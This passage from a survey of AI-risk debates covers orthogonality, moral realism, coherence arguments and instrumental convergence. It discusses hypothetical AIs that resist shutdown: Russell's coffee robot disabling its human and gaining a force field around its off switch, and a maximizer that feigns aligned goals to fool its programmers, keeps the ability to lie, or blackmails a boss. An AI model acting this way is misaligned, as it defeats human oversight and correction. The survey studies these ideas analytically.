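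He did not think it made the overall problem much easier. Soares had long said that the "lion's share" of the problem was how to point a powerful AI at any chosen goal. If so, even great progress in describing the right goal can make only a limited difference. The older texts can show that MIRI worried about both tasks, but not which is harder.

### From perfect values to safe instructions

About a year later, Barnett wrote that he stood by his argument but had worded it carelessly, and he restated it in terms of behaviour. He said that around 2015 many people on LessWrong expected an AI to follow a slightly wrong goal rigidly and literally, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. This version is easier to test and avoids the dispute over the word "understand". It applies to the models of the time, and one commenter had already asked whether such models would keep caring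 about people's wishes under much stronger optimization.

Part of the disagreement is about how much an AI has to get right. Yudkowsky's wish is safe only if it includes a whole morality, because the pump will exploit anything left out. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that even small flaws may be a problem in a system that optimizes the whole future according to its own values. He thinks people should instead build an AI that follows instructions safely, which he expects to tolerate many more errors. In his view, the most important requirement is that the AI rejects "rogue" options. A machine asked to make people happier would not need a complete theory of happiness, as long as it reliably refused to drug anyone without their consent.

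The word "reliably" covers much of Yudkowsky and Soares's worry, since the AI has to keep refusing when it is far more capable and meets situations its trainers never imagined. But refusing to drug people is a much smaller target than the whole of human morality, and Muehlhauser and Helm's genie could not ask its makers what they meant.

In the spring of 2026, people on LessWrong were still citing the story of the burning building in discussions of AI constitutions, which are documents that describe the values a company wants its models to have. A constitution can state in plain English that nobody should be drugged into happiness, and a model can already explain why, but the developers still have to train the model to act on it.

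## Would intelligence correct a bad goal? The philosophers' dispute since 2014

After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, philosophers looked more closely at the idea of a machine that knows what people want and doesn't care. Bensinger and Yudkowsky treat such a machine's knowledge and goals as separate, so its knowledge can be excellent even if its goals are terrible. Their critics suspect that the two are harder to separate, because a mind clever enough to understand everything else would also understand that its goal was worthless and give it up.

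### The realist objection

Moral realists can argue in three steps that intelligence would correct a bad goal. There are facts about what is good and bad, whatever anyone wants or believes. A sufficiently intelligent mind would learn these facts, much as it would learn physics. Learning them would move it to act on them. So a superintelligence that began by making paperclips would learn that paperclips aren't worth killing for, and it would stop.

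In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the Gothenburg mathematician Olle Häggström calls these steps moral realism (there are moral facts), moral cognitivism (a superintelligence would learn them) and moral internalism (it would then act on them). Philosophers usually use "cognitivism" for the weaker claim that moral statements can be true or false. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because the objection needs all three steps and philosophers dispute each one. Someone who is 70% confident in each step, given the steps before it, should give the whole argument 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

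The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that anyone who accepts a practical version of the orthogonality thesis can't also expect knowledge and enlightenment to make people morally better. He found it odd that the AI in the usual story understands moral philosophy better than any human, so as to deceive people, yet never applies it to its own goal. He admitted that this could happen but didn't think anyone should take it for granted. He also addressed the counterexample of Nazis who had doctorates and prestigious professorships, answering that most of them were second-rate scholars who resented better ones, with a few exceptions such as the physicist Pascual Jordan.

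Aaronson's evidence is about how often learning and decency go together in humans, so it bears on the practical question. One brilliant Nazi is enough to show that a person can be learned without being decent. Education can also appeal to concerns that humans already have and a machine might lack. A student who reads about a famine and sends money probably already cared about hungry people, and learned how many there were.

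An analogy with mathematics gives the second step some support. To take over the world, a machine would need a lot of mathematics, and it would learn much of it by reasoning, because numbers can't be observed. If reasoning can reach mathematical facts, it might reach moral ones too. But mathematicians have proofs and mostly agree about them, while equally gifted philosophers hold opposed moral views. More thinking may only make each of those views more consistent.

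Intelligent psychopaths are the obvious problem for the third step, because they know what other people call wrong and do it anyway. A realist can answer that humans often fail to do what they know they should, and that a fully rational machine would have no such weakness of will. This answer makes being moved by moral facts part of what "fully rational" means, so the realist still has to show that a machine that is superb at planning would be rational in that sense.

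Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Armstrong object to different parts of the argument. Bostrom mainly denies the third step, though his suggestion that an excellent planner might be unable to grasp moral facts would also block the second. Yudkowsky also denies the third step, arguing that a paperclip maximizer could know all about morality and use that knowledge only to predict what humans will do. Armstrong takes no side on whether there are moral facts and instead attacks the conclusion, asking whether every attempt to build a clever machine with a bad goal would fail.

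The orthogonality thesis is false if the three steps hold for every possible mind, because then nobody could build a superintelligent paperclip maximizer that kept that goal. If they hold only for most minds, or for the kind people are likely to build, the objection doesn't refute the thesis and is a claim about likelihood, as in Aaronson's version.

A moral superintelligence might still kill everyone. Häggström recalls a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom considers what would follow if hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, were true. A superintelligence that acted on this view would turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are not that arrangement, so it would convert them too. Bostrom suggested that people who still had a say might keep the Milky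 Way for themselves and give up the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, for hedonium. Some moral realists would say that if our extinction were for the best, we should not try to prevent it. Yudkowsky reasoned in much the same way in 1997, when he wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible.

### A machine that has to learn its goal

The philosopher Steve Petersen tried to reach a similar conclusion without relying on independent moral facts. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) argues from claims Bostrom already accepts, starting with the claim that a goal is difficult to write down.

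Like human values, the goal "maximize paperclips" is too complex to program by hand. Programmers would have to specify whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, is so flimsy that it would snap at once, or exists only in a computer simulation. They would also have to specify whether a clip counts if it could never hold any paper, because the machine has turned all the paper and everyone who might use it into more clips. They can't answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

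Petersen calls the old puzzle about this Hume's dilemma. If the machine adjusts its final goal for a reason, it must be judging the goal by some further standard, and that standard was its real final goal. If it adjusts the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and doesn't count as learning. Yet people seem to learn new final goals. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to cash, we think he has changed and is better for it. One could reply that Scrooge always wanted to be happy and only found better means, but "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists in is hard to tell apart from choosing a goal.

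Petersen answers that a mind can fill in a vague goal by looking for coherence, which means finding the version that best fits its beliefs and everything else it wants. Bostrom's favoured design for teaching values to an AI works roughly like this. The machine considers many candidate utility functions, gives each a probability of being the right one, and acts on the weighted average.

Suppose that a machine assigns a 30% probability to the idea that its makers wanted anything shaped like a paperclip, and 70% to the idea that they wanted clips someone could use. It scores plans from 0 to 100 under each idea. Turning everyone into clips scores 100 under the first and 0 under the second, so its weighted average is 30. An ordinary factory scores 10 and 90, so its weighted average is 66, and the machine builds the factory. But the result depends on the scale. If the machine counts clips instead,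 with no upper limit, turning everyone into clips might produce 10^30 of them and the factory a billion. Even with only a 30% chance that they count, the 10^30 clips would far outweigh the factory's billion, and the machine would choose the deadly plan.

Coherence alone doesn't make an agent good, and Petersen doesn't claim that it does. He mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. The good behaviour has to come from what the machine would also believe about the boundary between itself and others.

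A coherent agent makes plans that its future self will carry out. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Bostrom suggests that we might tell such agents apart by their "teleological threads", the lines along which a goal passes from one to the next. Petersen extends these threads back to the machine's predecessors, including its human designers. Petersen argues that if the machine expects its successors to serve its goals, it must see that its predecessors built it to serve theirs. It can easily guess why humans want paperclips and when they would not want more.

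A designer might have a malicious goal, such as revenge on her first boss. But she has predecessors too, and the machine would find no sharp line between her goals and other people's. It would end up looking for the goal that best fits everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this search "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

The step backwards is the hardest to accept, because an agent can know what produced it without adopting the producer's aims. The mad scientist might fully understand her parents' hopes for her without sharing them.

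Petersen makes a large exception for simple goals. If engineers could specify one paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the tolerances, a machine that maximized the number of such objects would have nothing to learn about its goal, and "we would still be in serious trouble". His argument therefore concerns likelihood and doesn't rule out the paperclip maximizer. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at 30%.

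Four years later, in *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) called his earlier argument pretty cold comfort and said that he had gone into the literature sceptical and come out scared. He now wanted engineers to aim for the right result deliberately, by giving a machine several simple goals that would blend into a complex one. His example is the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. Petersen invents scores for research, comfort and culture: 7, 8 and 4 for Harvard, and 5, 6 and 9 for Columbia. Harvard wins by 67 to 61 if the weights are 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 if they are 3, 3 and 4. The same simple goals can therefore blend into different complex ones, and a machine's designers would have to find a way to get the weights right.

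### Two senses of "intelligence"

Petersen accepts Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at finding means to ends. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who warn about AI don't keep to this definition. Müller and Cannon agree that intelligence in this instrumental sense can go with any goal. But they say that people who predict a superintelligent AI would escape human control mean general intelligence, which covers whatever humans can think about. An argument that changes the meaning of its main word halfway through is invalid, so Müller and Cannon try using one meaning throughout.

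If "intelligence" means general intelligence, they find the orthogonality thesis doubtful. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, for instance when two goals conflict. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could start to wonder why. A mind that greatly exceeds ours in almost every domain should be able to do this too.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon don't see why the machine would be dangerous. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human without threatening anyone. Omohundro described a chess computer that realizes it could play better with more processors and a secure electricity supply, and that killing all humans might be the safest way to get them. Müller and Cannon reply that an actual chess program has no information about electricity or humans. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and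 consider the wider world. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine with the general's ability could also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved Go program. In the usual stories, it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning". Yet it apparently can't think that stabbing people hurts them and is therefore best avoided, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled reason why it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

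Häggström replies that both kinds are open to the program in the sense that it can consider them, but it won't necessarily accept them. A more intelligent mind is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs. To an agent that cares only about Go, "killing all humans has negative utility" means that killing them would lead to fewer wins. If killing them would not lead to fewer wins, the sentence is false, and a superintelligence would know that.

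Häggström also argues that an AI reflecting on its final goal would judge any alternative by that goal. A paperclip maximizer that wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it would nearly always keep the old one. He grants that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, and says nobody knows how often it would, which may depend on its design. He doubts only that reflection would often change them. He holds that all intelligence is instrumental, so the argument cannot switch between two kinds of intelligence.

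The general in Müller and Cannon's comparison fits his view rather well. She gives up a battle to win the war, and her final goal stays the same. She could ask whether the war was worth winning, but her skill at moving troops wouldn't give her the answer.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal like paperclips, which realists deny. If there are moral facts that bind every intelligent mind, "killing all humans has negative utility" could be true whatever the Go program's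 goal is. The charge about two senses of "intelligence" therefore depends on the realist objection, or on some other reason to think that reflection leads to better goals.

Müller and Cannon say that defenders of the thesis could avoid this by holding that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to discover by reflection. But then, they argue, human extinction is a "risk" only by some people's standards, and people who disagree can't even discuss whose standards are better. Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man", since he is highly sceptical of moral realism yet argues about ethics almost every day.

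Müller and Cannon do not dispute the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, but they claim that the AI it shows to be possible is not the kind people fear. They add that, even if they are right, a purely instrumental AI could cause very great damage if people designed or used it badly. Häggström thinks that uncertainty about moral realism should lower our estimate of the risk, but not to zero. He puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at somewhere around 10%.

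### Agents with a reason to change their goals

Häggström had tested the theory he was defending a few years before. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence together, under the name of Omohundro-Bostrom theory, and looks for weaknesses in four places:

- **Goals that refer to the agent itself.** Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that wants to be stupid belongs here.
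- **The physicist Max Tegmark's challenge.** A goal may stop making sense as an agent learns more about the world. A machine that wants as many souls as possible to reach heaven has a problem when it concludes that there is no heaven.
- **Moral realism.**
- **Human motivation.** People don't seem to have clear final goals, and they try out new ones in a rather haphazard way.

Häggström found these criticisms "far from conclusive", but he concluded that the theory was tentative and that people should treat predictions based on it with some humility. The cases of self-reference and moral realism mostly concern which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The human case is more relevant to how likely they are, since people may build machines whose motives are as untidy as their own. Häggström suggests that humans are flexible about their goals because they don't know what they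 want, and that a machine able to inspect itself wouldn't have this flexibility. But humans are the only general intelligence anyone has seen, and they do revise their goals.

The heaven case is a problem for goal preservation. No new goal would send any souls to heaven, so the machine can't use its old goal to decide what to do next. In "Fully Autonomous AI" (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argued that the usual case for fixed final goals relies on questionable assumptions about what goals are, and that a general AI may well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. This claim concerns likelihood as well as possibility, but it offers limited comfort because the new goal may be no better than the old one.

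An agent may also change its goal deliberately because doing so serves the goal it already has. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that captures a paperclip maximizer and can read its code. The stronger AI demands that the maximizer adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. If the maximizer refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer agrees, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The maximizer works out that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

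Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop this idea using game theory, the mathematical study of how agents respond to one another. An agent will normally change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its current function better, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of its utility function.

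In their main story, a paperclip maximizer that is less intelligent than a human wants to become smarter so that it can make more paperclips. Once it reaches human level, it realizes that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want, expecting to make more paperclips as a result. Later it adds what the rest of humanity wants, for similar reasons, so it no longer wants to kill everyone by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

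Other changes would be less welcome. Suppose two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents would both get nothing.

An agent may also want to keep its ability to lie. Suppose it has to defend a castle that is as likely to be weak as strong. If everyone knows that the agent can't lie, it will announce a strong castle and keep quiet about a weak one, so the enemy can infer weakness from its silence. The enemy leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the fields when unsure. If the agent loses 10 in a raid and 100 when the castle is destroyed, an agent that can't lie loses 50 on average. One that can lie loses only 10, because the enemy doesn't believe what it says about the castle and so always raids.

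The same work separates two readings of the orthogonality thesis. On the strong reading, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal in every environment. On the weak reading, each such combination need only be possible in at least one environment. (Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms concern whether an agent needs a defect to keep its goal.) The examples count only against the strong reading, and the journal version added the word "Strong" to the title. Miller and colleagues say the full thesis applies if an AI is far more powerful than everyone else. They say the AI will probably change its goal somewhat if a few others are strong enough to matter. If it faces many equal rivals and can barely survive, they say, it will give up almost everything it wanted in favour of whatever best influences the others.

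Bostrom had already allowed for an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it, so none of this refutes him, but it does help with the practical question. An AI that people can still switch off has a reason to adopt goals they like, provided they can check that it has. If they can't, pretending serves its existing goals better, and Miller and colleagues say that the machine in their story would have preferred to fool humanity. The last kind of environment is not reassuring either, because the goals that survive there are the ones that help an agent survive, whether or not they are good for humans.

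Stuart Armstrong suggested a picture to Häggström that covers all these cases. As an AI revises its final goal, it moves through the space of possible goals and may come to rest somewhere. Almost any point can be a resting place if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only one can if every superintelligence must become moral. If there are a moderate number of resting places, people would need to find out which are good and start an AI close enough to one of them.

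### Whether values and beliefs come apart

All sides so far assume that a mind's beliefs are separate from its values, and they dispute whether better beliefs would change the values. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, questioned this division in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She rejects both Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite "diagonality thesis", on which final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She accepts that even ideal reasoning leaves some things open, such as an agent's utility function and its starting beliefs about matters no evidence can test, but she denies that this makes values independent of intelligence. In her view, parts of a mind can be oblique, meaning that intelligence influences them without fully determining them.

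Part of the reason is that an agent's choices don't reveal how much they depend on its beliefs and how much on its values. One machine might think rain and sunshine equally likely tomorrow, and value a paperclip made in the rain twice as much as one made in the sun. It gives rain a weight of 0.5 × 2 and sunshine 0.5 × 1, a ratio of two to one. A second machine might value all paperclips equally but think that rain has a probability of two thirds. Its weights have the same ratio, so both machines make the same choices about what to produce in which weather. If thinking and learning push a mind's beliefs in certain directions, and nothing in its behaviour distinguishes those beliefs from its values, it is hard to be sure that its values stay the same.

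The example has limits, because the two machines would behave differently after seeing a weather forecast, and an engineer might find separate parts for beliefs and values inside each. Taylor's point is stronger for minds that have no such parts, and for minds that replace their basic concepts, as the machine that wanted souls in heaven would have to do.

In a comment under her essay, Taylor says that people have less influence over the far future than the orthogonality thesis suggests, because a later mind would have to translate human values into its own concepts and the translation would differ from the original. She also objects that Yudkowsky's old proposal, that an AI should aim at what humanity would want if it knew more, assumes this translation is easy. Her thesis is mainly about what kinds of mind are possible, but if it is right, an AI's goal is less likely to last forever, whether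 the goal is good or bad.

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel goes much further in separating real intelligence from the kind Bostrom describes. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that evolved intelligence involves values from the start. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids a poison that might have killed it. Its sense of taste rejects the berry before natural selection can eliminate the animal, and Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors". A foul taste is both a judgment, because it is unpleasant, and a prediction that the food may cause illness. Living things have many such selectors, which often conflict, and no single utility function combines them.

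He thinks that any intelligence needs something like this because of the frame problem, the old problem in AI of how to ignore everything irrelevant. Chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has around 4 × 10^88 sequences of moves, more than there are particles in the universe. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10^2000 possible forms. No computer could check them all to find the one with the highest utility, so a mind needs values to decide what deserves attention. A machine that cared only about paperclips and set out to remove every obstacle would have to consider an endless list of them, including termites, sunspots, concrete rot and nesting birds.

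Heylighen argues that language models avoid the frame problem because they learn what is relevant from human writing, and that they absorb human values along with it. A model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will produce something like "morally wrong", because that is how people usually continue. It would never suggest using human flesh as raw material if asked to design the most productive paperclip factory, even if that were technically possible. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to such systems. He also thinks that they have no drive to survive or dominate, because they didn't evolve under competition for food and mates and because their users supply their goals.

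Heylighen's argument about relevance shows less than he claims. A mind does need some way to ignore most possibilities, but it doesn't have to use human values to do this. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, doesn't examine 10^88 sequences either. It learned which positions tend to lead to a win, and it was trained only to win. Heylighen can answer that chess is a small, closed world, and that nobody knows whether the same method would work for a single goal in the open world. But that answer leaves undecided whether a paperclip maximizer is possible, and he wanted to rule it out.

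The part about language models concerns likelihood, and it is more promising because it describes how people build AI. But human writing also contains war plans, frauds and much crime fiction, so a model trained on it can continue a murder story as well as it can a sermon. Heylighen warns that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the boss, and he wants developers to train such behaviour away. That warning is hard to reconcile with his claim that the chance of a monstrous intermediate step is zero.

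## Would capable systems pursue a single goal at all? The dispute from 2016 to 2022

Heylighen doubted that a single utility function could run a living mind, and Goertzel had earlier doubted that "optimizing" was a useful word for what a superhuman mind would do. If they are right, an AI may no more have a final goal than a city does. But MIRI's researchers thought they had a mathematical reason to expect powerful AI to maximize a single utility function, whatever its goal was.

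### The coherence argument

Yudkowsky gave this reason in a talk at Stanford in 2016 and in a longer essay the following year. He argues that an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.

The simplest example is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and $100. It pays $1 to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again, but only $97. After 33 rounds it has A and $1. No utility function fits these preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

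People can come to have cyclic preferences for understandable reasons. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a job candidate in 1955 who pays a dean $20 to replace an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 with an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. If the candidate cares more about rank than pay whenever the difference in pay is small, a third job with a middling rank and salary can complete the cycle, because the candidate would prefer it to the assistant professorship and prefer the full professorship to it.

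In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) calls going round in circles like this a dominated strategy, because the agent could have done strictly better by keeping what it had. He also gives an example without circular preferences. A hospital administrator with a fixed budget wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator buys the transplant when he could have bought ten dialysis machines, he saves one person instead of 30. To avoid all mistakes of this kind, he has to spend as if a life had one consistent price, even if he refuses to think of a figure.

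No real agent can check every possible trade, so none will be perfectly consistent. Yudkowsky replies that people wouldn't notice the inconsistencies of a machine much cleverer than they are. If we could spot one, the machine could too, and could correct it if that was worth the trouble, so to us it would seem to be maximizing some utility function.

The coherence argument gives no reason to expect one goal over another. There are six consistent ways to rank three pizza toppings, and any of them protects a diner from the money pump. Coherence is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

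Philosophers have questioned whether the mathematics supports even this much. People often cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s theorem, which shows that we can describe an agent as maximizing expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that the theorem doesn't involve exploitation, so showing that an agent loses by breaking one of the conditions requires a separate argument. He thinks no such argument works for the condition that an agent must be able to compare any two options.

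Suppose an agent can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, even when the Paris job comes with an extra $100. The agent might swap Paris plus $100 for Rome, then swap Rome for Paris without the $100. But it can avoid this loss by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything worse. Nobody can then exploit the agent, even though it has no utility function.

A reviewer of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* objects that Yudkowsky never mentions von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and relies on other theorems. This may clear the essay of misusing that theorem, but the agent choosing between Paris and Rome is a problem for the argument whichever theorem it uses.

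### Any behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, accepted the mathematics and objected to what people inferred from it. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, imagines a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the robot's next action, and define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is what the robot would do after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

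Over ten steps the robot scores 10. Any policy that makes a different choice even once scores 9 or less, so the robot maximizes *U* perfectly. We can write a similar function for an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". We can even write one for the agent that paid $99 to trade in circles, if it wanted exactly that sequence of trades.

Yudkowsky's examples rank outcomes, such as pizzas or lives saved, whereas *U* ranks whole histories, including the agent's own actions. The theorems allow both kinds of ranking. We therefore can't predict anything about what a system will do, including whether it will try to take over the world, if we know only that it maximizes some utility function.

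Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligence that only twitches, but he wants to show that the case for danger depends on such facts about the people who build AI. He rejects the claim that any intelligent agent must have goals, because a system could in principle predict the future very well and never use its predictions to choose an action. He thinks people probably will build agents with goals, but he bases this on what people want and how they train AI.

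He makes a similar point about the warning that even a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. If *U* mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe, the error leads only to a stubbed toe. The warning is plausible only for functions that describe large goals in the world and get an important part of them wrong. Omohundro's drives don't show that capable systems would have goals either, since Omohundro began by defining an AI as a system that has them.

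Some of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he meant only that an agent that already has goals must pursue them consistently. Shah answered that, whatever Yudkowsky meant, readers took him to be making the stronger claim.

Shah relied on an intuitive sense of "goal-directed". Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, suggests that a system is goal-directed, roughly, if the best way to predict it is to consider the consequences of its actions. A strong chess program passes this test, because a spectator who can't guess its next move can still predict that it will win. The robot fails, because a spectator would predict its behavior better by expecting it to twitch than by reasoning from *U*.

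### A pressure towards goals

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, thought Shah had shown what is logically possible when people wanted to know what is likely. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she argues that coherence matters if it makes some behaviour more probable, even if it rules nothing out.

She also denies that a system is coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function for it. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. In the same way, a twitching robot with conflicting preferences might stop twitching once it resolved them.

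Her more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. If the assistant wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change, though an observer could instead say that it just likes agreeing to things. Its makers also have a reason to fix it, and a rival product without the fault would have an advantage.

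Grace expects such repairs to make a system's existing preferences more consistent. If a creature sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen, it will probably settle on a rate in between. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated such as a ride on a dolphin. It will also pursue its existing goals more effectively because it wastes less.

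This pressure doesn't remove strange goals. Grace notes that a creature is consistent if it always pays fifteen on Tuesdays and ten on other days, so it has no obvious internal reason to change.

Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years, though machines have often done quickly what took evolution ages. The pressure may not apply to a system that has nothing resembling preferences. In a comment on her essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody had yet explained what it would mean for a real-world agent to be coherent.

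In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales suggests that it sometimes matters more to work out what sort of goals, if any, an advanced AI is likely to develop than to model how it makes decisions. This conclusion would suit both Shah and Grace.

### Dissent at FHI

By then two researchers at Bostrom's institute had published doubts about the idea of a single powerful agent. Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought people expected such an agent because they modeled AI on the human mind. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services. One system translates documents, another designs circuits, and a third checks the designs. Each does a bounded task with bounded resources, then delivers its result.

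These services could include AI research itself. People could use AI systems to develop better ones, and progress could become very fast without any system rewriting itself in pursuit of a goal. Drexler thought that a collection of such services could eventually do everything people wanted from a superintelligence. He accepted that people could also build dangerous agents, but thought they could get the benefits without doing so.

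Google Maps, an example Shah has used, shows why this is attractive. It plans routes better than any driver, yet it doesn't try to acquire more computers or stop anyone from switching it off. One critic answered that it works only within a map that people gave it. A system that had to build its own model of the world would discover that resources and survival are useful. But, as with Bensinger's genie, knowing that they are useful doesn't give the system a motive to pursue them.

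Drexler's report describes a safer way to build AI, but people may not choose it. A company that has to connect twenty services by hand and wait for someone to approve every step may lose to a competitor that gives the whole job to a single agent.

Ben Garfinkel, also at FHI, examined the classic arguments in a 2018 talk and a long 2020 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity. He objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often wrote as if engineers would first create a powerful intelligence and then give it a goal. Machine learning doesn't usually separate these steps. The training that teaches a robot to clean a house also shapes how it treats the vases and the cat, and a robot that destroyed them wouldn't be considered good at cleaning. Its makers would therefore have to solve much of the problem of goals to make it capable at all.

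Garfinkel also thought the classic arguments relied heavily on a sudden jump in ability. If progress is more gradual, people will encounter weaker versions of the problem first and can learn from them. His point about training resembles Sotala's example of the blocks and the sonnet and has the same limit, since a system may behave well in training to serve some other goal. Garfinkel did not conclude that AI was safe, and he wanted more research on the risks.

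### The robot that fetches coffee

In 2019 several well-known AI researchers argued on Facebook about whether a machine would seek power if nobody had designed it to. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written in *Scientific American* that intelligence doesn't create a drive for domination "any more than horns do". Someone later saved the exchange under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

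Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied with a simple mathematical model. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If there is a 1% chance that the human will switch it off, the robot will fetch 0.99 cups of coffee on average if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. The robot therefore presses the button, even though nobody programmed it to fear death or want power.

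Zador objected that killing people is risky because they may retaliate. If there is a 5% chance that retaliation would stop the robot, pressing the button brings only 0.95 cups on average, so the robot will leave the human alone. LeCun said that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would leave out safeguards. If the robot loses ten points for harming a human, pressing the button scores −9.

Both changes work, but neither contradicts Russell, who had claimed only that pressing the button was the best policy in the model he defined. They also leave the robot other ways to avoid being switched off. Zador argued that killing was an unlikely solution, since a sufficiently powerful robot could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to prevent. A penalty only for harming humans would not apply to the force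 field.

LeCun also said that the robot has no further reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. This may hold for a simple robot, but Bostrom described an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and keeps gathering resources to check its count. LeCun proposed building a second machine solely to stop the first. He thought the second would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Russell found the idea of armed guardian robots "terrifying". LeCun compared them to police whose jurisdiction covers only AI.

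LeCun and Russell drew different lessons from Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He offered this as evidence that people can correct a bad objective. Russell saw the same history as evidence that intelligent people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. The example supports both of them. For AI, the important question is whether people could still make the correction once the system was cleverer than they were.

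Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Alex Turner, who has studied power-seeking mathematically, later complained in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that nobody in the exchange had stated the question properly. He argues that they should have debated how likely seeking power is to be the best policy, given the environment and the objectives an AI might have. Russell had shown that a machine can seek power without a built-in drive for it, while LeCun was talking about the machines that people would choose to build.

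### Ngo and Yudkowsky

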